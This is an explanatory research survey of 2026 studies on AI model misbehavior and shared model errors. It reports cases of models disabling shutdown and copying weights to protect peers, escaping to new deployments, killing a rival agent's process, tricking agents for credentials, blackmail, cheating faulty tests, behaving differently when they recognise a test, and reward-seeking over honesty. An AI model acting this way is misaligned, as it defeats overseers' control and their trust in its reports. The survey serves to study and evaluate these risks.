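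Small details of the scenario mattered here too. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Before acting, the models read about their past dealings with the other model, which may have prompted them to role-play a loyal colleague. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause, and role-playing is one explanation the team considers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied weights frequently outside the artificial set-up, when the team ran it in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that companies use to run agents. The follow-up *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* varies the scenario further, for example by using real companies' names or making the agent choose between the other model and that model's trusted human partner.

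### Two Chinese studies of both countries' models

Researchers in China have twice tested both countries' models by one method. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, compared ten Chinese and three American models. The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University, scored each model from 0 to 1 on bad motives (M), such as power-seeking or flattery, on dangerous capabilities (C), such as hacking, and on evading monitoring (E). They then multiplied the scores:

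Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

The team multiplied each model's three scores because a model needs all three to escape control. A capable model with good motives is not a threat, and neither is a badly motivated one that can't do anything. For example, a model that scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.112. The 13 models' combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

The score was tested as a predictor of failures in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed only if it completed a harmful plan and got it past a monitor, GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 prepared to retrain a copy of a model on harmful data, Gemini 3 Pro killed a competing agent's process to free memory, and MiniMax-M2.5 tricked another agent into handing over its credentials. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models. For individual combinations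 of model and scenario, the correlation was only 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

The results did not divide by country. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro, which is similarly capable, failed more often. Five of the ten Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the study is better evidence about Alibaba's models than about Chinese models in general.

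Some of the harmful behavior was also less spontaneous than in the Berkeley study. In one published example, the standing instructions told the agent to hide a copy of an exploit before deleting the original, and Qwen3.5-397B did so. A model that fails such a case is obeying a harmful instruction, which is closer to misuse than to acting on a motive of its own.

Huang and colleagues also tested three Qwen models with reasoning on and off, and reasoning raised their scores for bad motives by 18% to 33%. If reasoning affects Kimi K3 similarly, it is unlikely to be why Kimi K3 behaved better on Moonshot's service, and the filter is the more likely explanation.

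The second study includes a European model. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 model variants, described by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Each agent was running as a service on a group of servers and had to keep that service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. An agent could launch more copies within the same deployment, where the process would remove them again, or escape by creating a separate deployment. Selected results:

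| Model | Developer's bloc | Launched copies | Escaped to a new deployment | Went above three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | China | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Europe | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 20% | 0% | 0% |

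The two DeepSeek models differed by 50 points on escape, more than DeepSeek-V3 differed from either American model in the table. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten runs per model, so a gap of 20 or 30 points could easily be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Whether escaping was misconduct is also debatable. The agent's instructions said it "must take appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and Liu and colleagues count a new deployment both as completing the task and as a sign of danger. Mistral's model probably scored 0% because it didn't work out that its copies would be removed again, not because it respected a limit, since it launched copies in every run and often too many. A small Mistral model from early 2025 is weak evidence about European models, and the blackmail test, the Berkeley study and Huang and colleagues' study include no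 European models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reinforcement learning can reward a coding agent for cheating on its tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents also pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any task it could not complete.

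When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been accepted, when 20% of agents cheated, than after, when 82% did.

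Vaid's six main models are all American, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid tested no European models and only one Chinese model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, in a side test that also included Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both Qwen and Llama cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The planted cheats generally came from gpt-5.6-luna, so the Qwen result is weak evidence that an American model's cheat can spread to a Chinese model working on the same project. It is weak because Qwen and Llama gave single replies instead of working as full agents.

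Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. GPT-4.1 cheated in about 86% of such runs. But this ranking may not hold in other experiments. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When a model recognises the test

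A model that realises it is being tested may behave well because it expects someone to check, or behave worse than it otherwise would because it treats the situation as a game. Either way, its score is a poor guide to what it would do in real use. If one model recognises the test and another doesn't, their scores don't measure the same thing.

This problem affects the August 2026 blackmail results. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's transcripts, and every one included a statement by the model that it was being tested. Anthropic's name appeared in 53, and the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the 2025 study, appeared in 42. The model's training data probably included text about the study. Statements about being tested appeared in 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and none of GPT-4o's.

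The audit gives some reason to doubt that Claude behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. If the 61% applies to the blackmail runs, Claude didn't mention a test in 39 of them, and it didn't blackmail in any of those 39. Its true blackmail rate when it doesn't mention a test is therefore probably below about 8%. GPT-4o never mentioned a test and blackmailed only 13% of the time, so a model can have a fairly low rate without recognising the scenario.

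Kimi K3 sometimes blackmailed even when it recognised the test. In 100 blackmail runs on Together's servers, it said the situation was not real in 91 and blackmailed in at least 22, so it did both in at least 13. In another scenario, where it could let someone die, it recognised the test in 98% of runs and never did harm.

This evidence depends on what the models write down. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and even explicit statements are hard to count. Agarwal found test awareness in all of a set of 100 transcripts, while one AI judge found it in 93 of them and another in 73.

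A tester can also tell the model outright whether a scenario is real. GPT-4.1 took the harmful action in 18.75% of cases when Chen and colleagues told it that the situation was simulated, and in 21.25% when they told it that its actions had real consequences. That is a difference of ten cases over 400 scenarios, which could be chance. We don't know whether Claude or DeepSeek would respond as little, and a fair comparison of the two would need new scenarios that aren't described in either model's training data.

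## Whether models make the same mistakes

Most of the tests so far compare how often models fail, which is weak evidence of whether one model would catch another's failures. Multiple-choice exams are better because researchers can check whether two models chose the same wrong answer on each question. Models from different companies agree on wrong answers much more often than they would by simple chance. However, hard questions and tempting wrong answers could explain much of the overlap, and the main studies group models by company, not by country.

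### Counting shared wrong answers

Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss 200 questions on a 1,000-question exam with four options per question. If their failures are independent, they should both miss about 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 of the same questions. Each question has three wrong options, so models that choose among them at random should give the same wrong answer on a third of those 40, or about 13. Suppose the models actually miss 100 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them. Their error agreement is 60/100 = 0.60, compared with 0.33 by chance.

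*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with a chance level of only 13% because most of the questions have ten options. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

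Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, error agreement was 0.066 higher if the same company made both models and 0.076 higher if the models had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added 0.022. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. The HELM coefficients imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 0.135 more than two models of average accuracy, about six times the effect of a shared company. On the Hugging Face data, the same calculation gives 0.05, slightly less than the effect of a shared company.

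Part of the accuracy effect may come from the exams. The questions that accurate models miss are mostly the hardest ones and those with a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, all models that give the right answer are marked as making the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason why GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident wrong answers on a science exam.

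Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the American firm Writer, Palmyra X v3, both missed about 22% of the exam questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. If one company had built its model on the other's, that would explain such close agreement. A study that sorts models by country could likewise treat a Chinese and an American model as independent when one was built on the other.

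There is a little evidence on Mistral. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then compared some of the scores with human ratings. More accurate models again made more similar errors, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. The paper doesn't report results for Mistral's pairs separately, and this part of the study included no Chinese models.

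### A score that adjusts for accuracy

Error agreement ignores questions that only one model misses, although those are the questions on which a second model helps. It also treats a confident answer and a near-guess alike. To fix both problems, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a score called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

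CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The first term, c_obs, is the observed agreement. It is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from the probabilities it gives the options, averaged over all questions. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives this chance for a single question.

The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracy:

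c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the right option, and n is the number of options per question. The first product is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they then pick the same wrong option. Subtracting c_exp from c_obs leaves the agreement beyond chance, and dividing by 1 − c_exp makes complete agreement equal to 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less.

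In the example, both models are right on 700 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60. If each model puts all its probability on one option, c_obs is 0.76 and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. CAPA is then 0.107/0.347, or about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. The models they discuss, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024.

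They also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the exam (51% against 41%). The nine judges came from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral, and all nine showed this bias even after the team controlled for accuracy. This bias is therefore one of the few flaws that a single study has found in models from all three blocs.

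### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Both chance levels rest on the assumption that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this choice can decide the result. (Monoculture here means that models' outputs agree too much.) A claim that models agree "too much" needs a null model, which is a description of how independent models would behave. Here is the exam again under different null models:

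| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the two models did | 100 | 60 |
| Independent, with all questions equally hard | 40 | 13 |
| Independent, with 400 hard questions | 100 | 33 |
| Independent, with 400 hard questions and a tempting wrong option on each | 100 | 59 |

The third row works like the bank's hard emails. Each model independently misses half of the 400 hard questions and none of the other 600, so both miss 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why they give the same wrong answer. In the last row, three quarters of the wrong answers on each hard question are the same option, and the other two options get an eighth each. Two independent wrong answers then match with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59. The two models have no connection, yet their results are almost the same as the real pair's, and their CAPA score is also about 0.31.

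Jo and colleagues made a similar adjustment to data from the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(model j gets item i right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item. Φ again turns a number into a probability. The team treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula can also account for tempting wrong options. They then checked whether models still agreed more than the formula predicted. Most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

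This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so it works worst when the models in the sample are most alike. If they have all learned the same falsehood from the web, the formula treats a question about it as hard and doesn't count their shared error as a sign of similarity. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their training. The same models looked alike once the team added other companies' models.

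The Hugging Face results are more conclusive than HELM's. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models split into two clusters. Differences between subjects, such as mathematics and reading, did not explain the split. It matched the models' developers and families better, so the researchers conclude that some of the similarity between these models is real.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, provide further evidence that hard questions don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. For each pair of models, they measured how much more the replies could be compressed together than separately, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then tested the models on ten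 unrelated benchmarks. Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, they estimated how often two models' wrong answers to a question would match by chance from how often other models' wrong answers to it matched.

The less similar two models' replies were, the fewer wrong answers they shared. This held on all ten benchmarks after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). A single scale of difficulty can't easily explain why some equally accurate pairs shared more wrong answers than others, because all pairs answered the same questions. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for dissimilar replies gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose models were just as accurate individually.

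Models' mistakes can overlap heavily. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote scored lower than the best model, since weaker models can also outvote it.

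### Forecasts

Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys, because events settle them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so Spiro also removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was then 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise" and cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

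The correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence of shared bias than it appears, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose that half the questions end in yes and that two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. (The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so each error has a variance of 1/3, and the correlation is 1/4 divided by 1/3.) The models did much better than random numbers, so the calculation doesn't apply to them exactly, but it shows that a correlation near 0.77 can arise without shared bias.

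All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. This is a better sign of a shared flaw, but it covers only three American models, two of them from 2024. Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasters had picked up the models' biases, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Open-ended answers

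Replies to requests with no right answer can show whether Chinese and American models have the same habits, though similar replies aren't mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They turned the replies into vectors with an OpenAI program and measured how similar the vectors were. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so it was almost as close to the American model as to the Chinese one. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

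These scores need a baseline too. Jiang and colleagues used unrelated replies, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the higher baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. It weakens the claim that all models think alike, but it barely affects the comparison between DeepSeek's two scores, because both came from the same requests.

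One-word answers can be compared without a similarity program. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short instructions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories with human data, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their replies, compared with 36% for people's most common answer.

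Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were. An answer that makes up a share s of the other models' answers scores about −log₂(s) bits, so a 50% share scores 1 bit and a 25% share scores 2. The 53 models from leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese labs averaged 1.59, so the two groups were almost equally conventional. If the Chinese models had shared their own favourite answers, they would have scored much higher than the American ones, because American models made up more than half of the field.

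Two older Mistral models, Mistral Nemo (3.10 bits) and Mixtral 8x22B (2.78 bits), were among the most unusual. Much of this was due to random variation between attempts rather than a distinct set of preferences. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, Mistral Nemo's score fell to 1.98 bits.

The census was in English, which may hide differences. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh reports that when models were asked to pick a word in each of 44 languages, "serendipity" was the most common choice only in English. The most common choice was "sun" in Russian and Spanish, "peace" in Hebrew and Arabic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. The language of the prompt changes the answers a great deal, as it does with political tone.

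### Sorting by country

Kim, Goel, Jo and their colleagues sort models by company, family or accuracy, and don't test whether a Chinese and an American model share fewer errors than two American ones. In the closest test, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. On a typical document, each model selected 14 of 70 sentences. For each pair of models, they took the number of sentences both had selected, subtracted the overlap predicted from sentence position and length, and divided the rest by the number each had selected. The median was 0.090 for pairs from the same country and 0.095 for pairs from different countries. Both equal about 1.3 shared sentences beyond the predicted overlap, compared with 0.6 for two human readers.

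Models from the same country were not visibly more alike than models from different countries, but the sample was lopsided. The study compared 94 same-country pairs and 59 cross-country pairs from three countries, which is possible only if 14 models came from one country, three from another and one from the third. Given the companies listed, the 14 must be American, the three Chinese and the last one from Mistral. So 91 of the same-country pairs were American and only three were Chinese, and the study provides almost no evidence on whether Chinese models resemble one another. It also measures shared judgement and can't show whether models make the same mistakes, because choosing important sentences has no correct answer.

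One test offers weak evidence that American and Chinese models make different kinds of mistakes. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked three models from each country to match Chinese internet slang with English expressions. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often picked an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max were more prone to overly literal translations, as was GLM-5.2 when the prompt was in English. However, two models that make the same kind of mistake may make it on different questions.

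Similar failure rates don't show that models make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that Chinese and Western open models made up information at almost identical rates, with an odds ratio of 1.003, where 1 means no difference.

A proper test would compare how often models make the same mistakes in two groups of pairs: models from different companies in the same country, and models from different countries. It would leave out pairs from the same company, because otherwise a company's own habits would look like a national trait. Researchers would also have to match the groups on accuracy, since accurate models agree more. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in requests that shift power, shows that such matching is possible. Its 24 models include American and Chinese groups with average capability scores of 58.2 and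 60.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test would also need a baseline for chance agreement that accounts for hard questions and tempting wrong answers, and exams in Chinese as well as English. Derivative models should go in a separate group, because an American model built on Qwen could make Chinese and American errors look more alike. A quick first step would be to add "same country" as a variable in Kim and colleagues' regression, whose code and data are public, although the models are now old.

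Models from different countries may share errors about as often as models from the same country, since even changing the model family seems to make little difference. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, the rate of shared false verdicts was 8.4% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, the rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. But the less accurate models in the study appeared only in the cross-family pairs, which could have hidden a benefit from mixing families.

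Europe would be the hardest bloc to include. Mistral's models alone provide no pairs of European models from different developers, and adding the Swiss Apertus and the Polish Bielik would provide only three pairs. The comparison would be fair only if all three developers' models were about equally accurate.

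## Shared training text and shared training methods

Two companies can build similar models without copying from each other, because they train on much of the same text and use similar post-training methods to turn the trained model into an assistant. Shared text better explains political tone, which shifts with the language of the question in both American and Chinese models. Post-training probably explains more of the similarity in moral answers. Neither cause explains much about how models behave as agents, where companies with similar methods often get very different results.

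### From Common Crawl to a training corpus

Most developers start from Common Crawl, an open collection of web pages that goes back 18 years, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Developers strip out menus and adverts, identify each page's language, and remove duplicates and spam. Many also run a classifier that scores how closely each page resembles text they consider good, such as encyclopaedia articles, and discard pages that score low. Developers then add books, scientific papers and computer code, and decide how often each source will appear in training. Two companies can therefore make rather different corpora from the same crawl, but a fluent page that many sites have copied will probably end up in both.

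English accounts for a little over 40% of the pages in recent web crawls and Chinese for about 5%, but developers change these proportions a great deal. Meta reported that the training text for Llama 2, released in 2023, was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the corpus for DeepSeek-V2 contained about 12% more Chinese than English. Alibaba has disclosed that it trained Qwen 3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, but not how much of each. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus reported that about 40% of its training text was in languages other than English. Mistral keeps its training data private, so outsiders know little about the mix of languages used to train Europe's most widely tested models.

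### Chatbot text on the web

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, chatbots have written a growing amount of the text on the web. People paste answers into forums, shops publish product descriptions drafted by a model, and programmers upload code that an assistant wrote. Later web crawls collect this text, so a developer in Hangzhou or Paris who uses them trains partly on the output of American chatbots, even without ever querying one. Quality filters are unlikely to remove much of it, because chatbot prose is fluent and tidy.

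A later model can pick up phrases, opinions, habits of refusal and even a name this way. After its release in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This could have happened because DeepSeek deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, as some people concluded, or because the web already contained many conversations with ChatGPT.

It is hard to say how much stray chatbot text changes a model's values. Tice and colleagues produced a large shift in behavior with synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the corpus, but they wrote those documents to cause such a shift. Ordinary chatbot text is mostly about recipes, homework and software.

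### Chinese state media in American models

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence that training text carries political influence across borders. It reports six studies on Chinese state media.

CulturaX is a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared runs of five words with news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. State-coordinated text was about 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia.

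A matching page didn't necessarily come from a state outlet. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explained to Princeton SPIA that newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the same phrasing until it looks like part of the general information environment. A developer therefore can't remove it just by blocking government websites. The comparison with Wikipedia may overstate the imbalance in training, because developers often repeat Wikipedia several times and use most web pages once. The count also doesn't establish whether ChatGPT or Claude was trained on the state media, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered it out.

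Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models supplied the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did with general web text from CulturaX. If the companies had removed all such text from their training data, the models should have scored much lower, so they very probably trained on it. Official language is formulaic, though, so a model might guess some of the endings. Even if a model has memorised a slogan, that doesn't show that the slogan affects its other answers.

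In an experiment, the researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra training had made no difference. The researchers' own article for Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that when asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the altered one called China "a democratic country". Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so the shift did not come merely from training on more Chinese text.

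This is the only one of the six studies that demonstrates cause and effect, but it can't establish how large the effect is in a commercial model. The researchers warn that a model is more easily influenced by its most recent training documents, and these documents came last. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little Chinese text before, which may have made its views on China easier to change. In a commercial model, post-training could then strengthen the slant or remove it. The experiment also showed that the slant spreads to other languages, mostly those with similar writing systems, because a model breaks their text into some of the same pieces.

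Commercial models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as we would expect if they had learned from state media in the same way. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also held when AI judges rated the answers and when the questions came from real users. It was stronger in larger models and also appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea.

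State media may be only part of the reason. Censorship also removes criticism from Chinese text, whereas English text about China includes a lot of work by foreign journalists, whom Chinese censors can't edit. The audits can't separate the effect of state media from that of censorship. If a developer filtered out all state media, the Chinese corpus would still be short of criticism.

The final study covered 37 countries, each with one dominant language. In countries with low media freedom, models favoured the government more in the local language than in English. The language made little difference in countries with high media freedom, where the local-language answers were sometimes slightly less favourable. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that people everywhere write more warmly about their own government than foreigners do, because that would produce the gap in countries with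 high media freedom too.

The link between low media freedom and official-sounding answers is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Countries with little media freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much text exists in their languages. A model trained on little Turkmen text might give bland, official-sounding answers in Turkmen even if Turkmenistan's press were free.

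The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by then companies had essentially retired the commercial models in it. So the team repeated the analyses with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and added DeepSeek and Grok. Good Authority reports that the findings held, including in an audit of GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. None of the commercial models it names is European.

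### Influence in both directions

Someone who avoids DeepSeek because of Chinese censorship but asks ChatGPT about Chinese politics in Chinese will still get answers affected by that censorship. This can happen without any Chinese official planning it. The researchers have no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past, but they expect governments to try now that so many people use them.

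American norms presumably reach Chinese models by the same route, since Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English text, but the evidence for this is less direct. *State Media Control* does not include a matching experiment, which would continue the pretraining of a Qwen or DeepSeek base model on American newspapers, then ask it about divorce, free speech or children's duties to their parents. Chinese models do answer surveys like Americans, but this could have other causes.

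The two flows are also probably unequal. State-coordinated Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, so people who use models in English will seldom see its effects. English is the largest language in Common Crawl and a major part of the training corpus in every bloc, so the assumptions of English-language writers have more chances to spread. But much English text comes from outside the United States. A model could learn that homosexuality is acceptable from British, Dutch or Indian writers as easily as from American ones, which fits the earlier finding that "American" is too narrow a label for the shared values.

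### A common recipe for assistants

Training methods have spread as freely as the text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, dates the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022, which combined supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 began what Lambert calls the RL era, with several rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

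American companies now use Chinese methods too. In 2026 Xiaomi introduced a technique with MiMo-V2-Flash in which a developer trains several specialist models, for example one for each subject, then uses them all to teach a single final model. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that have adopted it. The technique is a form of distillation, but the teachers are the developer's own models, so it doesn't require distilling a rival's model.

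The same training algorithm will make a model more polite or more rude depending on which answers developers reward. Shared methods therefore produce similar characters only if developers also reward similar things, which they do for several reasons.

One shared method is harmlessness training, a form of preference tuning in which the developer marks the less harmful of two replies as better. Companies in every bloc want an assistant that doesn't insult customers or explain how to make a bomb, so their choices will mostly agree, except on politics. A model from any bloc that has learned to put avoiding harm first will probably also rate "care" highly on a moral questionnaire.

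Another reason is that developers share the ratings used to train models. In 2022 Anthropic released a large set of comparisons in which American crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, and anyone could train on their choices. In 2023 researchers led from Tsinghua University in Beijing released UltraFeedback, which contains replies to about 64,000 requests, scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. Hugging Face then used GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback to tune Zephyr, a chatbot built on open weights from the French company Mistral.

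Feedback written by models can also pass on principles that the second developer has never read. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for Claude that drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Anthropic uses principles from the document to generate training data. If a developer elsewhere asks Claude to judge which of two answers is better, the judgement will partly reflect that document. (Training on a rival's outputs without permission is a separate matter from using a public dataset, though the effect on the model may be similar.)

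Common benchmarks probably also make models more alike. Developers compare candidate versions of a model on well-known tests and keep the ones that score well, so a habit that raises scores can spread through the industry even if nobody rewards it directly. It is hard to tell how strongly this affects values, as opposed to mathematics or coding.

The evidence is direct at least for shared fine-tuning data. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on the same data moved their opinions in the same direction, although the two base models had been trained on different corpora.

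### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning may also create similar failures. A model could learn to do the task, or it could learn to work out what its grader (the judge or automatic check that scores its attempts) rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks about a world in which graders reward one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes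 code in the style its own graders reward, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. When GPT-5.5 was given the preferences in a prompt, it recognised the test and chose the users' style.

They measured the difference in log-odds. If R is how often a model shows some feature, such as double quotation marks, then

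gap = logit R(grader rewards it, other authority opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes it, other authority prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logarithm makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority.

The team applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as the run went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. So the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, not just better at recalling the documents.

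The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could only finish the work by using it. The documents stated either that graders reward finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The last column applies the formula above to the published rates:

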